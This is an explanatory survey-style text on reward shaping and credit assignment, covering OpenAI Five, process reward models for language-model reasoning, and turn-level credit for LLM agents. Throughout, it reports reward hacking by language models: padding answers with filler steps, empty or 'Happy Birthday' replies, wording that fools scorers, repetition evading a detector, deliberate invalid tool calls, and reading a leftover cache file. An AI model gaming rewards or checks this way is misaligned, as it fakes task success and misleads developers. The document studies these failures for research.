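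The size of the reward for winning makes the researchers' explanation plausible. Once the enemy's reward is subtracted, a win is worth 5 points and a loss is worth -5, so winning 55 percent of games instead of half adds only 0.5 points per game on average. A small drop in the rewards for gold or towers could cancel that gain, or random variation could hide it. Discounting shrinks the gain further for decisions early in the game. An agent trained on shaped rewards can miss a better policy even if it never obviously exploits the rewards.

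The third case concerns the Divine Rapier, a very valuable item that falls to the ground if the hero carrying it dies, where an enemy can pick it up. When the agents in Rerun began using it, their reward and TrueSkill fell. The agents kept improving when the researchers repeated the experiment without the item.

Reward and skill fell together here, so this was not reward hacking either. The researchers suggest that the Rapier made rewards vary so much that the critic could no longer learn reliable estimates. In the original run, they introduced the item only after raising team spirit to 1, which may be why the problem did not appear. At that setting heroes share all rewards, so passing a Rapier from one teammate to another changes nobody's share. But the researchers did not test their explanation by measuring the critic's errors or by repeating Rerun with full team spirit.

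Mistakes in the reward could also go unnoticed because the agent still played well. The version that beat amateur teams in June 2018 had been trained with a bug that heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25. Other odd behaviour came from the game's rules rather than the reward. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) traces the system's constant attacks to a special rule that gave every hero its own courier, a unit that delivers items. The couriers kept bringing healing items, so heroes did not have to retreat.

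### Why the shaping mostly worked

In the experiments, intermediate rewards greatly sped up learning, at least at a small scale, and the lane penalty contributed little. The results also support starting with low team spirit. Berner and colleagues report no experiment that removed the subtraction of the enemy's reward or the decay over time, and none that varied the rewards for gold, kills or towers one at a time. Any explanation of why this particular set of rewards worked is therefore partly inference.

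One likely reason is that most of the rewards were hard to collect without getting closer to a win. A team can destroy each tower only once, and doing so opens the way to the enemy's base. Heroes can collect gold again and again, but it buys items that help them win fights. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, could keep hitting the same three targets without getting closer to the finish.

The opponent probably helped too. A Dota 2 team that only collects gold gives its enemy time to destroy its base, whereas no other boat could stop the one in the lagoon. In self-play, the enemy is equally strong and improves at the same rate. If one version of the policy neglected to defend or attack, a version that did both could beat it, and the subtraction would turn the winner's rewards into the loser's penalties. This protection is incomplete because self-play corrects only weaknesses that the opponents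 happen to exploit. In the public games, 29 human teams found ways to beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games in total.

The researchers also tracked how well the agent won games. About every two hours during training, they updated its TrueSkill rating from 750 games against opponents of known strength, so they would have quickly noticed if it was earning more reward but winning less. When they introduced new actions or items and the rating fell, they undid the change and tried again more slowly.

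Scale may explain more of the final result than any detail of the rewards. OpenAI attributes the improvement from losing at The International to beating OG to eight times as much training computation. With enough experience, a critic can learn long chains of cause and effect even from noisy rewards, and the agent has more chances to discover that a quick gain leads to a loss.

Designers were still adding intermediate rewards to games in 2026, and sometimes had a language model write them. Wang, Tang and colleagues did this in experiments with grid worlds far shorter and simpler than Dota 2.

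## Scoring the reasoning steps of language models

OpenAI Five's designers could attach rewards to events that the game recorded, such as the fall of a tower. A written solution to a maths problem has no such events. A program can check the final answer, but a person or another model has to judge whether an intermediate step was a good idea. A process reward model, or scorer for short, gives a number to each step of a piece of reasoning, while an outcome reward model gives one number to the whole answer.

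Developers can have a language model write many answers to a problem and use step scores to pick the best one, which leaves the language model unchanged. They can also use the scores as intermediate rewards during training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), found that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at choosing between answers. Their advantage in training is less clear, partly because language models learn to exploit them.

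### Where the step labels come from

A scorer learns from labeled steps. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people judge the steps of solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and released the resulting dataset, PRM800K, in 2023. They used their scorer to choose among 1,860 answers to each problem by a version of GPT-4. Liu and colleagues report that it chose a correct answer 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome reward model.

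Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a method called Math-Shepherd replaced them with sampling. A language model continues a solution several times from the end of each step, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. VinePPO samples the same way throughout training, but Math-Shepherd does so beforehand, to train a scorer that can rate new steps with little compute.

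These labels can be badly wrong. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used a version that marked a step as correct if any of eight continuations succeeded. Suppose a step contains a mistake that the language model corrects in 20 percent of continuations. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent, so the faulty step will usually be marked as correct.

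PRIME, a method from 2025, needs no step labels at all. It uses two copies of a language model, one of which stays fixed as a reference. The other copy learns from whole answers that a program has marked right or wrong. The score of a step is

score = β × log(probability of the step under the trained copy / probability under the reference copy)

where β is a constant. Training adjusts the copy so that this formula, applied to a whole answer, gives a high number for right answers and a low one for wrong answers. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the answer's score splits by itself into a score for every token. A step that is twice as likely under the trained copy earns 0.69β, and a step that is equally likely under both earns nothing.

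PRIME keeps training the copy on new attempts while the policy learns, so it can lower an exploit's score after it appears, much as the human judges of Atari clips could. But this works only for tasks where a program can check the final answer.

### Three meanings of a step score

Scorers also differ in what their numbers mean. A score can say that a step is correct, that success is likely from here, or that the step made success more likely. For example, suppose a language model has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem, and consider four possible next steps:

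| Next step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | Yes | 40% | 0 |
| Make a substitution that simplifies the problem | Yes | 70% | +30 points |
| Begin a valid calculation that leads nowhere | Yes | 25% | −15 points |
| Make a slip that the model often catches later | No | 35% | −5 points |

People who label steps for correctness would give the first three steps the same mark. Scoring each step by the model's chance of success after it distinguishes the three, but gives the restatement 40 percent, even though the chance was already 40 percent before that step. Only scoring by the change in that chance gives the restatement zero.

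In the terms used for critics, the chance of success is a value estimate and the change in that chance is an advantage. The distinction matters a great deal when training adds the scores together, but little when a developer only wants to find the first mistake in a finished solution.

### Adding up the scores

Adding up step scores gives 9 to an answer with ten safe steps that score 0.9 each, but only 2.85 to an answer that solves the problem in three decisive steps that score 0.95 each.

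Even with a reward for the right answer, a short correct solution may score lower than a long wrong one. Gao and colleagues gave 5 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point per step. With those weights, the three decisive steps and their correct answer earn 7.85 points, less than ten safe steps that end in a wrong answer.

The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters using PPO, and tested it on MATH:

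| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answers, with both changes to the step scores | 31.4% |

The 11.2 percent was measured after the first of five passes through the data, because performance degraded badly in the later passes. The model had learned to write many short steps. In one answer, about a sequence of numbers, it began with steps that scored above 0.9, then continued with single words and an emoji. The answer scored 146 points in total, which requires more than 140 steps because no step can score above 1.

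The scorer correctly gave the filler steps low scores, such as 0.12 for "ready" and 0.13 for "nothing". But any score above zero adds to the total, so the model gained by writing another step, however poor. A more accurate scorer would have reduced the gain from padding but not eliminated it.

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

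reward = min(score − η, 0)

If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and the step "ready" gets −0.78. The model therefore loses points for bad steps and can never gain any by adding more steps.

The second repair rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. Adding the rewards from any step onward cancels the later scores and leaves only that step's own score. The last step gets no score, because the check on the final answer covers it. A step therefore gets no credit for the filler that follows it. This resembles potential-based shaping, except that shaping subtracts the previous score. The total still depends on the first step the model chooses, so the guarantee about the best policy doesn't apply.

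Two more familiar remedies, a fixed penalty per step and a correction for length, were less reliable. When the researchers padded correct solutions, either remedy could still give the padded version a higher total than the original.

Using clipping and differences together removed the harm, but raised accuracy by less than 1 percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. That is a small gain for the work of building a scorer when a developer can check answers automatically.

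DeepSeek decided that scoring individual reasoning steps wasn't worthwhile. Its January 2025 report on the R1 reasoning model lists process reward models, which do this scoring, among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek argued that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labeling does not scale. A learned scorer also invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the training process. The company still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers.

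### Paying for progress

A scorer that measures the change in the chance of success gives padding nothing to collect. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, built their method on this idea. They credit each step with

credit = policy's chance of success after the step + α × change in the prover's chance of success

The prover is a second policy, and α sets the weight given to the change in its chance of success. The researchers estimate that chance by sampling continuations from the prover, then train a scorer to predict the change.

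Measuring progress with a different policy from the one in training can add information that the policy's own advantages do not. Training on final results already estimates those advantages, so adding them again would not change the direction of the update. VinePPO measures the same advantages, only with less noise. And if the policy almost never solves a problem, its chance of success is close to zero before and after nearly every step, so its own progress provides very little information for training.

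A very strong prover is no better, because it can solve the problem after almost any step. Suppose the policy succeeds 10 percent of the time after one step and 20 percent after another. A prover that makes four attempts with the same policy, and succeeds if any is right, will succeed 34 and 59 percent of the time, which widens the gap from 10 points to 25. With 32 attempts, the rates are 97 and 99.9 percent, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. Setlur and colleagues found that four attempts worked best when they used the scores to search for answers. In training, a prover with 2 billion parameters worked best even for a policy with 9 billion.

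The policies trained this way were over 7 percentage points more accurate than those trained on outcome rewards alone, and needed about a sixth as much training to reach the same accuracy. This is among the strongest results in favour of step scores.

The researchers also tried rewarding a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question, because a strong prover can still solve a restated problem and so every restatement scored highly. The prover's predictions were accurate, but the policy was being rewarded for a good position it already had. In the experiments on treating means as ends, the same mistake made an agent stay where it was.

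### Judging an answer by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, a NeurIPS paper, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the reward hacking comes from adding up the step scores. Developers who use a scorer to choose between answers usually judge each answer by its lowest-scoring step. Training instead adds up the scores, and a scorer's success at choosing between answers doesn't justify doing that. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and the steps after it get zero. In practice, PURE uses a weighted sum in which the lowest scores count most.

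One example is a wrong answer with nine steps. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the first mistake is in step 5. The scorer gives negative numbers to steps it rates as incorrect.

| Step | Score | Credit when scores are added | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
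| 5 (first mistake) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Adding the scores makes the planning steps more likely and the solving steps less likely, even though the whole attempt failed. The policy can improve its total by planning and then stopping, and Cheng and colleagues saw it learn to do this. PURE makes all nine steps less likely, and the first mistake most of all.

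They trained a scorer on PRM800K and used it to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 problems:

| Training | Average on five maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Checked answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, added | About 30% |
| Step scores, PURE | 49.3% |
| PURE, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

When the researchers added up the scores, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not they mixed in checked answers. The figure in the table is from step 80. PURE matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30 percent as many steps. A model that other researchers trained with PRIME averaged 48.9 percent on the same tests.

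The mixed version's 5-point lead over checked answers alone is less reliable than it looks, because about 4.5 of those points come from one set of 40 competition problems, on which it scored 82.5 percent against 60 percent. On the other four tests, the two were never more than 3.3 points apart, and checked answers alone scored higher on one. But the mixture also did best with two other starting models, by 2.7 and 3.8 points, so it probably helps.

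PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When step scores were the only reward, the number of correct answers fell sharply at training step 270 while the step scores rose. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rates each reasoning step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless opening can't account for the missing solution. Cheng and colleagues consider this unavoidable with scorers of this design. Adding checked answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to prevent the hacking, presumably because an empty reply can never earn the reward for a correct answer.

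Even the mixture failed when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with a different model. At about step 360, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly, so the checking program gave them full reward. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving no reward to answers that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

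The minimum has a weakness of its own, which a comparison of three answers makes plain:

| Answer | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten safe steps that score 0.9 each | 9 | 0.9 |
| Three decisive steps that score 0.95 each | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| One harmless sentence that scores 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding a step can lower the score but never raise it. Padding therefore no longer helps, and the safest answer is the one with the fewest steps.

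### High scores for wrong and empty answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) showed how quickly a policy can find this kind of answer. They trained a language model with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME maths exam, with step scores as the only reward, and used two publicly available scorers in separate runs. For the Skywork scorer, which predicts the chance of success, an answer's reward was the score of its last step. For the Qwen scorer, which looks for the first error, the reward was the answer's lowest step score.

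| Scorer | Reward after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Above 0.8, from about 0.1 | 3–4% at its peak |
| Qwen | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

The abstract sums up both runs as a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 percent.

With the Qwen scorer, the policy eventually gave every problem the same reply: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the reply's lowest step score is perfect.

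The policy trained with the Skywork scorer wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of the reward came from style, the researchers had the trained policy answer problems from the 2025 exam, then rephrased its answers without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original model, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 after rephrasing, so rephrasing removed 43 percent of the gain. In an earlier test with ordinary solutions and a larger Skywork scorer, rephrasing had lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, so the trained policy had evidently found wording that the scorer overrated. The other 57 percent of the gain remained after rephrasing, but accuracy was too low for better mathematics to explain most of it.

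These runs were a harsh test because the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the AIME is very hard for a model of that size. The exam has 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3 or 4 percent is about one problem. A policy that can hardly ever solve a problem has almost no way to raise its reward except by exploiting the scorer. The results show that both scorers can be exploited, but not how often a stronger policy would exploit them on problems it can sometimes solve.

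The results also don't refute Cheng and colleagues' finding that adding the step scores makes training collapse much sooner, because Tiwari and colleagues never tried adding them. But their Qwen run ended as PURE's did without checked answers, with the model giving replies that had nothing to mark wrong. Taking the minimum step score seems to be a good defence against padding but no defence against empty replies.

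An earlier test in the same study had made the Qwen scorer look safe. The researchers searched for 100-token strings that would raise the score of flawed solutions. With the smaller Skywork scorer, the best string raised the average reward on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. With the Qwen scorer, the reward fell slightly. They suggest that using the minimum step score as the reward protected the Qwen scorer, since raising one step's score does not help if another stays low. A policy in training, however, could leave out the flawed steps altogether.

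### Scoring the chance of a first mistake

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, designed a scorer whose step scores can be added safely, at least as far as padding is concerned. For each step, it estimates h, the probability that the first mistake happens there, given that everything before it was right. The reward is

reward = log(1 − h)

This reward is never positive, and the rewards for all the steps add up to the logarithm of the chance that the answer contains no mistake. If each of ten safe steps has a 10 percent chance of being the first mistake, their rewards total −1.05, which corresponds to a 35 percent chance that the answer is right. Three decisive steps at 5 percent each total −0.15, or an 86 percent chance, so the shorter solution now scores higher.

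In a comparison on six maths tests, again with a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were as follows:

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step scores | 36.9% |
| PURE, without checked answers | 42.2% |
| Checked answers only | 43.7% |
| First-mistake scores | 48.5% |
| First-mistake scores and checked answers | 49.7% |

The model that used ordinary step scores filled its answers with repetition, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The model that used first-mistake scores did better than the one that used checked answers on all six tests, though some of the tests are small. The biggest difference was on the 2024 AIME, where it solved 13 problems and the checked-answer model solved 9. Adding checked answers to the first-mistake scores lowered the 13 to 10. The method still relied partly on known answers, because the scorer learned from Math-Shepherd's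 labels, which come from checking answers.

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, using the logarithm of the chance of no mistake so far as the potential. The guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply here, because it requires a separate reward for the task and a potential that returns to zero at the end. The runs without checked answers had no task reward, so the policy could maximise only the potential left at the end. The method therefore depends on the accuracy of the scorer's estimate for the whole answer. Here too, a single harmless sentence would score almost perfectly if the scorer found no mistake in it, although training stayed stable in the reported runs.

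Choosing between finished answers can also expose a scorer's errors. In another experiment, they trained a version without labels for where the first mistake occurred. It picked a correct answer 47.0 percent of the time from 8 candidates but only 38.2 percent from 128. With more candidates, it was probably more likely to overrate a wrong answer and pick it, like the critic that picks the highest of ten noisy estimates. For the version trained with all the labels, the same increase in candidates raised accuracy from 53.0 to 56.6 percent.

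Several newer methods use step scores in ways that depend on whether the final answer is correct. Liu and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning in code generation only if the program passes its tests. PAPO uses step scores only to compare correct answers with one another. PROF uses them to select which attempts to train on, rather than as rewards, keeping correct answers with high scores and wrong answers with low ones. Under Posterior-GRPO and PAPO, an empty reply or a padded wrong answer gets no reward for its steps, but padding a correct answer might still increase its reward if the method adds up the step scores.

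## Crediting single turns in long tasks by language-model agents

A scorer can often tell whether a line of algebra is correct, but a web search or a click is hard to judge before anyone knows where it leads. Developers therefore train many agents on the final result alone, often with GRPO. Every turn of an attempt then gets the same credit, whether it helped or not.

Wasted turns can survive training for this reason. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on WebShop, the simulated shopping site. At the end of training, agents trained with GRPO still took about 7.8 steps per task, while those trained with the researchers' method, which gives more credit to turns that look necessary, took about 5.8.

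Longer attempts dilute the signal further. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a report on the company's coding model, gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error message and carries on. One such mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward.

Several recent methods keep the final result as the only reward but change how the turns share the credit for it.

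### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for cases where several attempts at a task reached the same state, such as the same page of search results. It then compares what followed:

same-state credit = (return from this visit − average return of all visits) / standard deviation

GiGPO adds this to the credit that GRPO gives the whole attempt:

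credit = whole-attempt credit + ω × same-state credit

where ω is a fixed weight. Suppose four attempts to buy a snack reach the same page of results. Gamma is 0.9, so each extra turn before a successful purchase lowers the return by a tenth.

| Attempt | What the agent does next | Return | GRPO credit | Same-state credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the right product and buys it | 0.90 | +1 | +1.36 |
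| 2 | Opens the wrong product, goes back, and buys the right one four turns later than in attempt 1 | 0.59 | +1 | +0.56 |
| 3 | Opens the wrong product and buys it | 0 | −1 | −0.96 |
| 4 | Opens the right product but orders the wrong size | 0 | −1 | −0.96 |

GRPO provides no signal here about which product to open, because each choice led to one success and one failure. The same-state credits average +0.20 for the right product and −0.20 for the wrong one, because the detour in attempt 2 delayed the reward.

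The comparison also helps when a task is already lost. If every attempt that reached a certain state failed, the same-state credit there is zero, so GiGPO doesn't further penalize the turns that followed.

But with only four visits, the estimate is noisy. In attempt 4 the agent opened the right product, but that choice gets the same −0.96 as the wrong choice in attempt 3. VinePPO reduced this kind of noise by having the model continue many times from the same point, which agents often can't do.

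States that look identical may also differ. GiGPO matches states by the text the agent sees, and a kitchen sink looks the same whether or not the agent has already cooled the pot it is carrying. Zhang constructs a case where something hidden affects the result, and shows that records of the text, actions and rewards aren't enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

### Asking the model in hindsight

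Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, does not need matching states. It adapts hindsight credit assignment, which asks whether an action looks more likely once the outcome is known. After an attempt, the researchers add the successful final state to the prompt and have the agent's own model calculate how likely each of its actions now looks. They divide each probability by the average for the attempt:

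ratio = probability of this action in hindsight / average probability of the attempt's actions in hindsight

If an attempt has three actions with hindsight probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, dividing each by their average of 0.7 gives ratios of 1.29, 1.29 and 0.43. The researchers multiply the final reward by each ratio, standardise the results across the group, and add them to GRPO's credit. The model only scores text it has already written, so this takes about 8 percent of the training time.

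In a successful attempt, HCAPO sets any negative hindsight credit to zero, so a wasted turn keeps the credit GRPO gave it and the turns that look necessary get more. In a failed attempt with a reward of zero, multiplying the reward by the ratio changes nothing. HCAPO would also blame the correct choice in attempt 4.

The original hindsight method divided by the action's probability before the outcome was known, so irrelevant actions got no credit. But HCAPO divides by an average over the attempt, so it may give an action extra credit just for being routine.

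The shorter attempts on WebShop suggest that the scores identify some wasted actions. Tan and colleagues also report that redundant actions became rarer during training. This is weaker evidence, because they used an action's hindsight score to decide whether it was redundant, and the method trains the agent to raise that score.

### Deciding how far to trust the credit for one turn

*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how noisy GiGPO's comparisons can be. In the first, an agent correctly selected a snack's flavour in two attempts, both of which succeeded. One attempt took 8 steps and the other took 23, because the agent wandered off afterwards. GiGPO gave the same correct click a credit of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one.

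In the second example, the task was to put a cooled pot on a stove. In four visits to the same state, the agent washed the pot, which does not cool it. One attempt succeeded anyway because of later actions. GiGPO gave the washing a credit of 4.13 in that attempt and −0.74 in each of the three failures, so a useless action received about +0.48 on average.

Their method, AdaStep, replaces GiGPO's fixed weight with a separate one for each state. The weight estimates how much of the variation in returns comes from the choice of action:

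weight = variance explained by the action / total variance of the returns

In the snack example, the right product has an average return of 0.45 and the wrong one 0.30, but the returns within each pair differ by far more than the averages do. By a simple calculation, the choice of product explains only 4 percent of the variance. With a weight of 0.04, the credits would be almost the same as GRPO's, which is reasonable because four attempts provide so little evidence.

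AdaStep assigned credits of 1.07 and 0.35 to the correct click. It assigned the washing 0.86 in the successful attempt and −0.56 in each failed one, an average of about −0.2.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which decides the mixture by how surprising the agent's response was. Surprise is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. With c as the surprise of a turn divided by the average for the attempt, the formulas are

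λ = 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1

credit = (1 − λ) × whole-attempt credit + λ × same-state credit

The reasoning is that an uncertain model is more likely to be choosing between actions with different consequences, so the finer comparison is worth its extra noise. But a response can also be surprising only because of its wording, so the paper's proof has to assume that variation in wording is limited.

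The researchers tested the rule on ALFWorld, the text-only household simulation, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| How the two credits were combined | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole-attempt credit only | 85.9% |
| Same-state credit only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture tested | 93.1% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the turns of each attempt | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Shuffling the weights among the turns lowered success by more than 8 points, which is good evidence that surprise helps identify where to trust the finer comparison. GACA's lead over the best fixed mixture is less certain, because it is only about five of the 128 test tasks.

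### How much the finer credit helped

Most of these methods share the same two benchmarks and the same family of base models, Qwen2.5. The table gives published success rates in percent for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
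| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 or 67.4 | 72.8 or 75.2 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

Finer credit clearly beats GRPO's uniform credit in these tests, but the differences among the finer methods are harder to interpret. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is well within the variation between runs. The two papers also report different GiGPO figures for WebShop, and HCAPO trails the higher ones at 7 billion parameters. On seven question sets that require a search engine, HCAPO averaged 48.3 percent at that size, against 47.2 for GiGPO.

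GACA's lead is larger, but its ALFWorld results come from one trained model of each size, tested at its best point in training. GiGPO's ALFWorld scores rose to 93.3 and 95.6 percent when other researchers trained it with updated software and a longer history of past turns. Much of GACA's lead over the older GiGPO scores may therefore not come from how it assigns credit. AdaStep improved on GiGPO by up to 9.36 points across three base models and three benchmarks, the third being ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments.

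### Paying for chosen actions

A designer could instead reward behaviour that usually helps, such as searching, checking an answer or citing a source. The agent would then earn points for the behaviour even when it doesn't help.

Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, prove that such a bonus can change the best policy. Their example has only two actions: SUBMIT, which leads to a good result worth 1 point, and CHECK, which leads to a bad result worth nothing. A bonus of more than 1 point for CHECK changes the best action from SUBMIT to CHECK, even though CHECK still leads to the bad result.

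Even if the reward for a single check is much smaller than the reward for success, an agent can earn more by checking repeatedly than by finishing the task. Suppose each check earns 0.05 points, a correct answer earns 1 point, and an attempt can last 50 turns. An agent that only checks earns 2.5 points, while one that checks nine times and then submits a correct answer earns 1.45. Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem.

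Yi and Song trained a controller that chooses an agent's next type of step, such as retrieving information, checking or revising, while leaving the language model unchanged. They rewarded the controller only for the final score. They also tested an agent that had to check before every submission. In eight settings, forced checking changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.3 points, so a bonus for checking would have rewarded a step with little value of its own.

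The trained controller checked in only 6 to 18 percent of attempts. It raised accuracy by 18.2 points on retail customer-service tasks, 13.2 on database tasks and 10.0 on coding, with small changes in the other five settings. The coding score included marks for testing and checking, so part of that gain may come from the outcome reward directly crediting those steps. The same procedure produced both the training rewards and the test scores. *The Horizon Gap* warns of a related problem, that the training and evaluation signals for agents may share assumptions about what counts as progress.

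Rewarding single steps can still help if designers limit the reward. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), an agent writes a short verdict on its own progress before each action. A favourable verdict adds 0.1 points and an unfavourable one subtracts 0.1. Fifty favourable verdicts would add 5 points, compared with 1 for completing the task. The researchers acknowledge that this reward is not potential-based and could lead the agent away from the real goal.

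Training therefore gave no reward for the verdicts during the first 40 steps, full reward from step 50 to step 70, and then a reward that shrank towards zero. On ALFWorld, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 86.7 percent with GRPO, 91.4 percent when it wrote verdicts without being rewarded for them, and 96.9 percent when it was rewarded. Twenty steps at full reward may have been too few for the agent to learn to praise itself.

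### Tool calls that did no work

Agents can also make empty tool calls when individual calls earn no reward. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, use the term "tool-call hacking" for cases where an agent earns a high reward by making valid calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. They retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools, and rewarded it only for the format of its output and the correctness of its answer.

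The retrained agent made 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 percent to the browser that reads the pages found. It scored lower than the version with fewer tools on five of seven question sets, which suggests that this preference did not help. When the researchers replaced the contents of some tool responses with the single word "content", the agent often carried on as if it had found what it was looking for. They describe this as a consistent pattern but give only one example and do not count how often it happened.

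Their remedy does reward behaviour the researchers chose, but with safeguards. After each tool response, the agent must state whether the response was helpful and cite the passages it used. A valid statement adds 1 point and an invalid one subtracts 1. The researchers average these points over the attempt, so extra calls can't raise the total. An agent could still get the full score by always reporting that nothing was helpful.

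A second reward discourages that. The researchers replace a cited passage with unrelated text and reward the agent if it becomes less confident that the response was helpful. When the agent has dismissed a response, they insert a relevant-looking passage and reward the agent if it becomes more confident. A third reward at first depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As training succeeds, it depends more on whether the answer is correct.

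With a 7-billion-parameter model, this agent beat the retrained DeepResearcher by 4 to 11 points on all seven question sets, with answers graded by another language model. It had also first been trained on examples written by GPT-5, but those examples alone produced a much weaker agent, so the rewards probably account for most of the improvement.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its commercial coding model, Composer, on the responses of real users and can release a new version every five hours. At first, the developers discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

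In the second case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to users' code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. The rate of editing fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward. They could not simply penalise questions, because a question is the right response to an unclear request.

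The empty action earned no bonus in either case, but Composer still gained by avoiding a likely penalty. Designers therefore have to consider what reward an agent gets by doing nothing useful, as well as which actions they reward.

Dividing the final reward more precisely among turns does not help if that reward is wrong. In training Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and rewarded the model for restoring them. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. A method that credits the decisive turn would have credited the turn that found the cache.

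### From short simulations to long tasks

ALFWorld and WebShop tasks are short and artificial compared with real work. GACA's tests limited attempts to 50 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop. Both are simulations in which many attempts pass through exactly the same states, which GiGPO requires. In a software project, two attempts will rarely have made exactly the same changes to every file. Zhang's survey of 69 papers published up to July 2026 says agent tasks typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and lists much longer tasks as an open problem.

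*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested turn-by-turn credit on harder research questions. When an agent's history gets too long, the agent summarizes it and cites the earlier turns that mattered. The method treats these citations as a first guess at credit. An agent could cite every turn, so the method compares the citations with those from other attempts at the same question, counting two searches as the same if they found mostly the same documents.

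In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets extra credit. It gets even more if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cited it, but no extra credit if a failed attempt also cited it. In a failed attempt, a cited turn can get extra blame if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cited it. The adjustment only multiplies the credit from the final result, so an agent can't turn a failure into a gain by citing more.

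On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, this method beat the strongest other trained agents by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so these leads are about seven and five questions. The method also assumes that each turn contributes independently to the result, an assumption Minsky doubted in 1961. But a search may be useful only because an earlier one found the right name.

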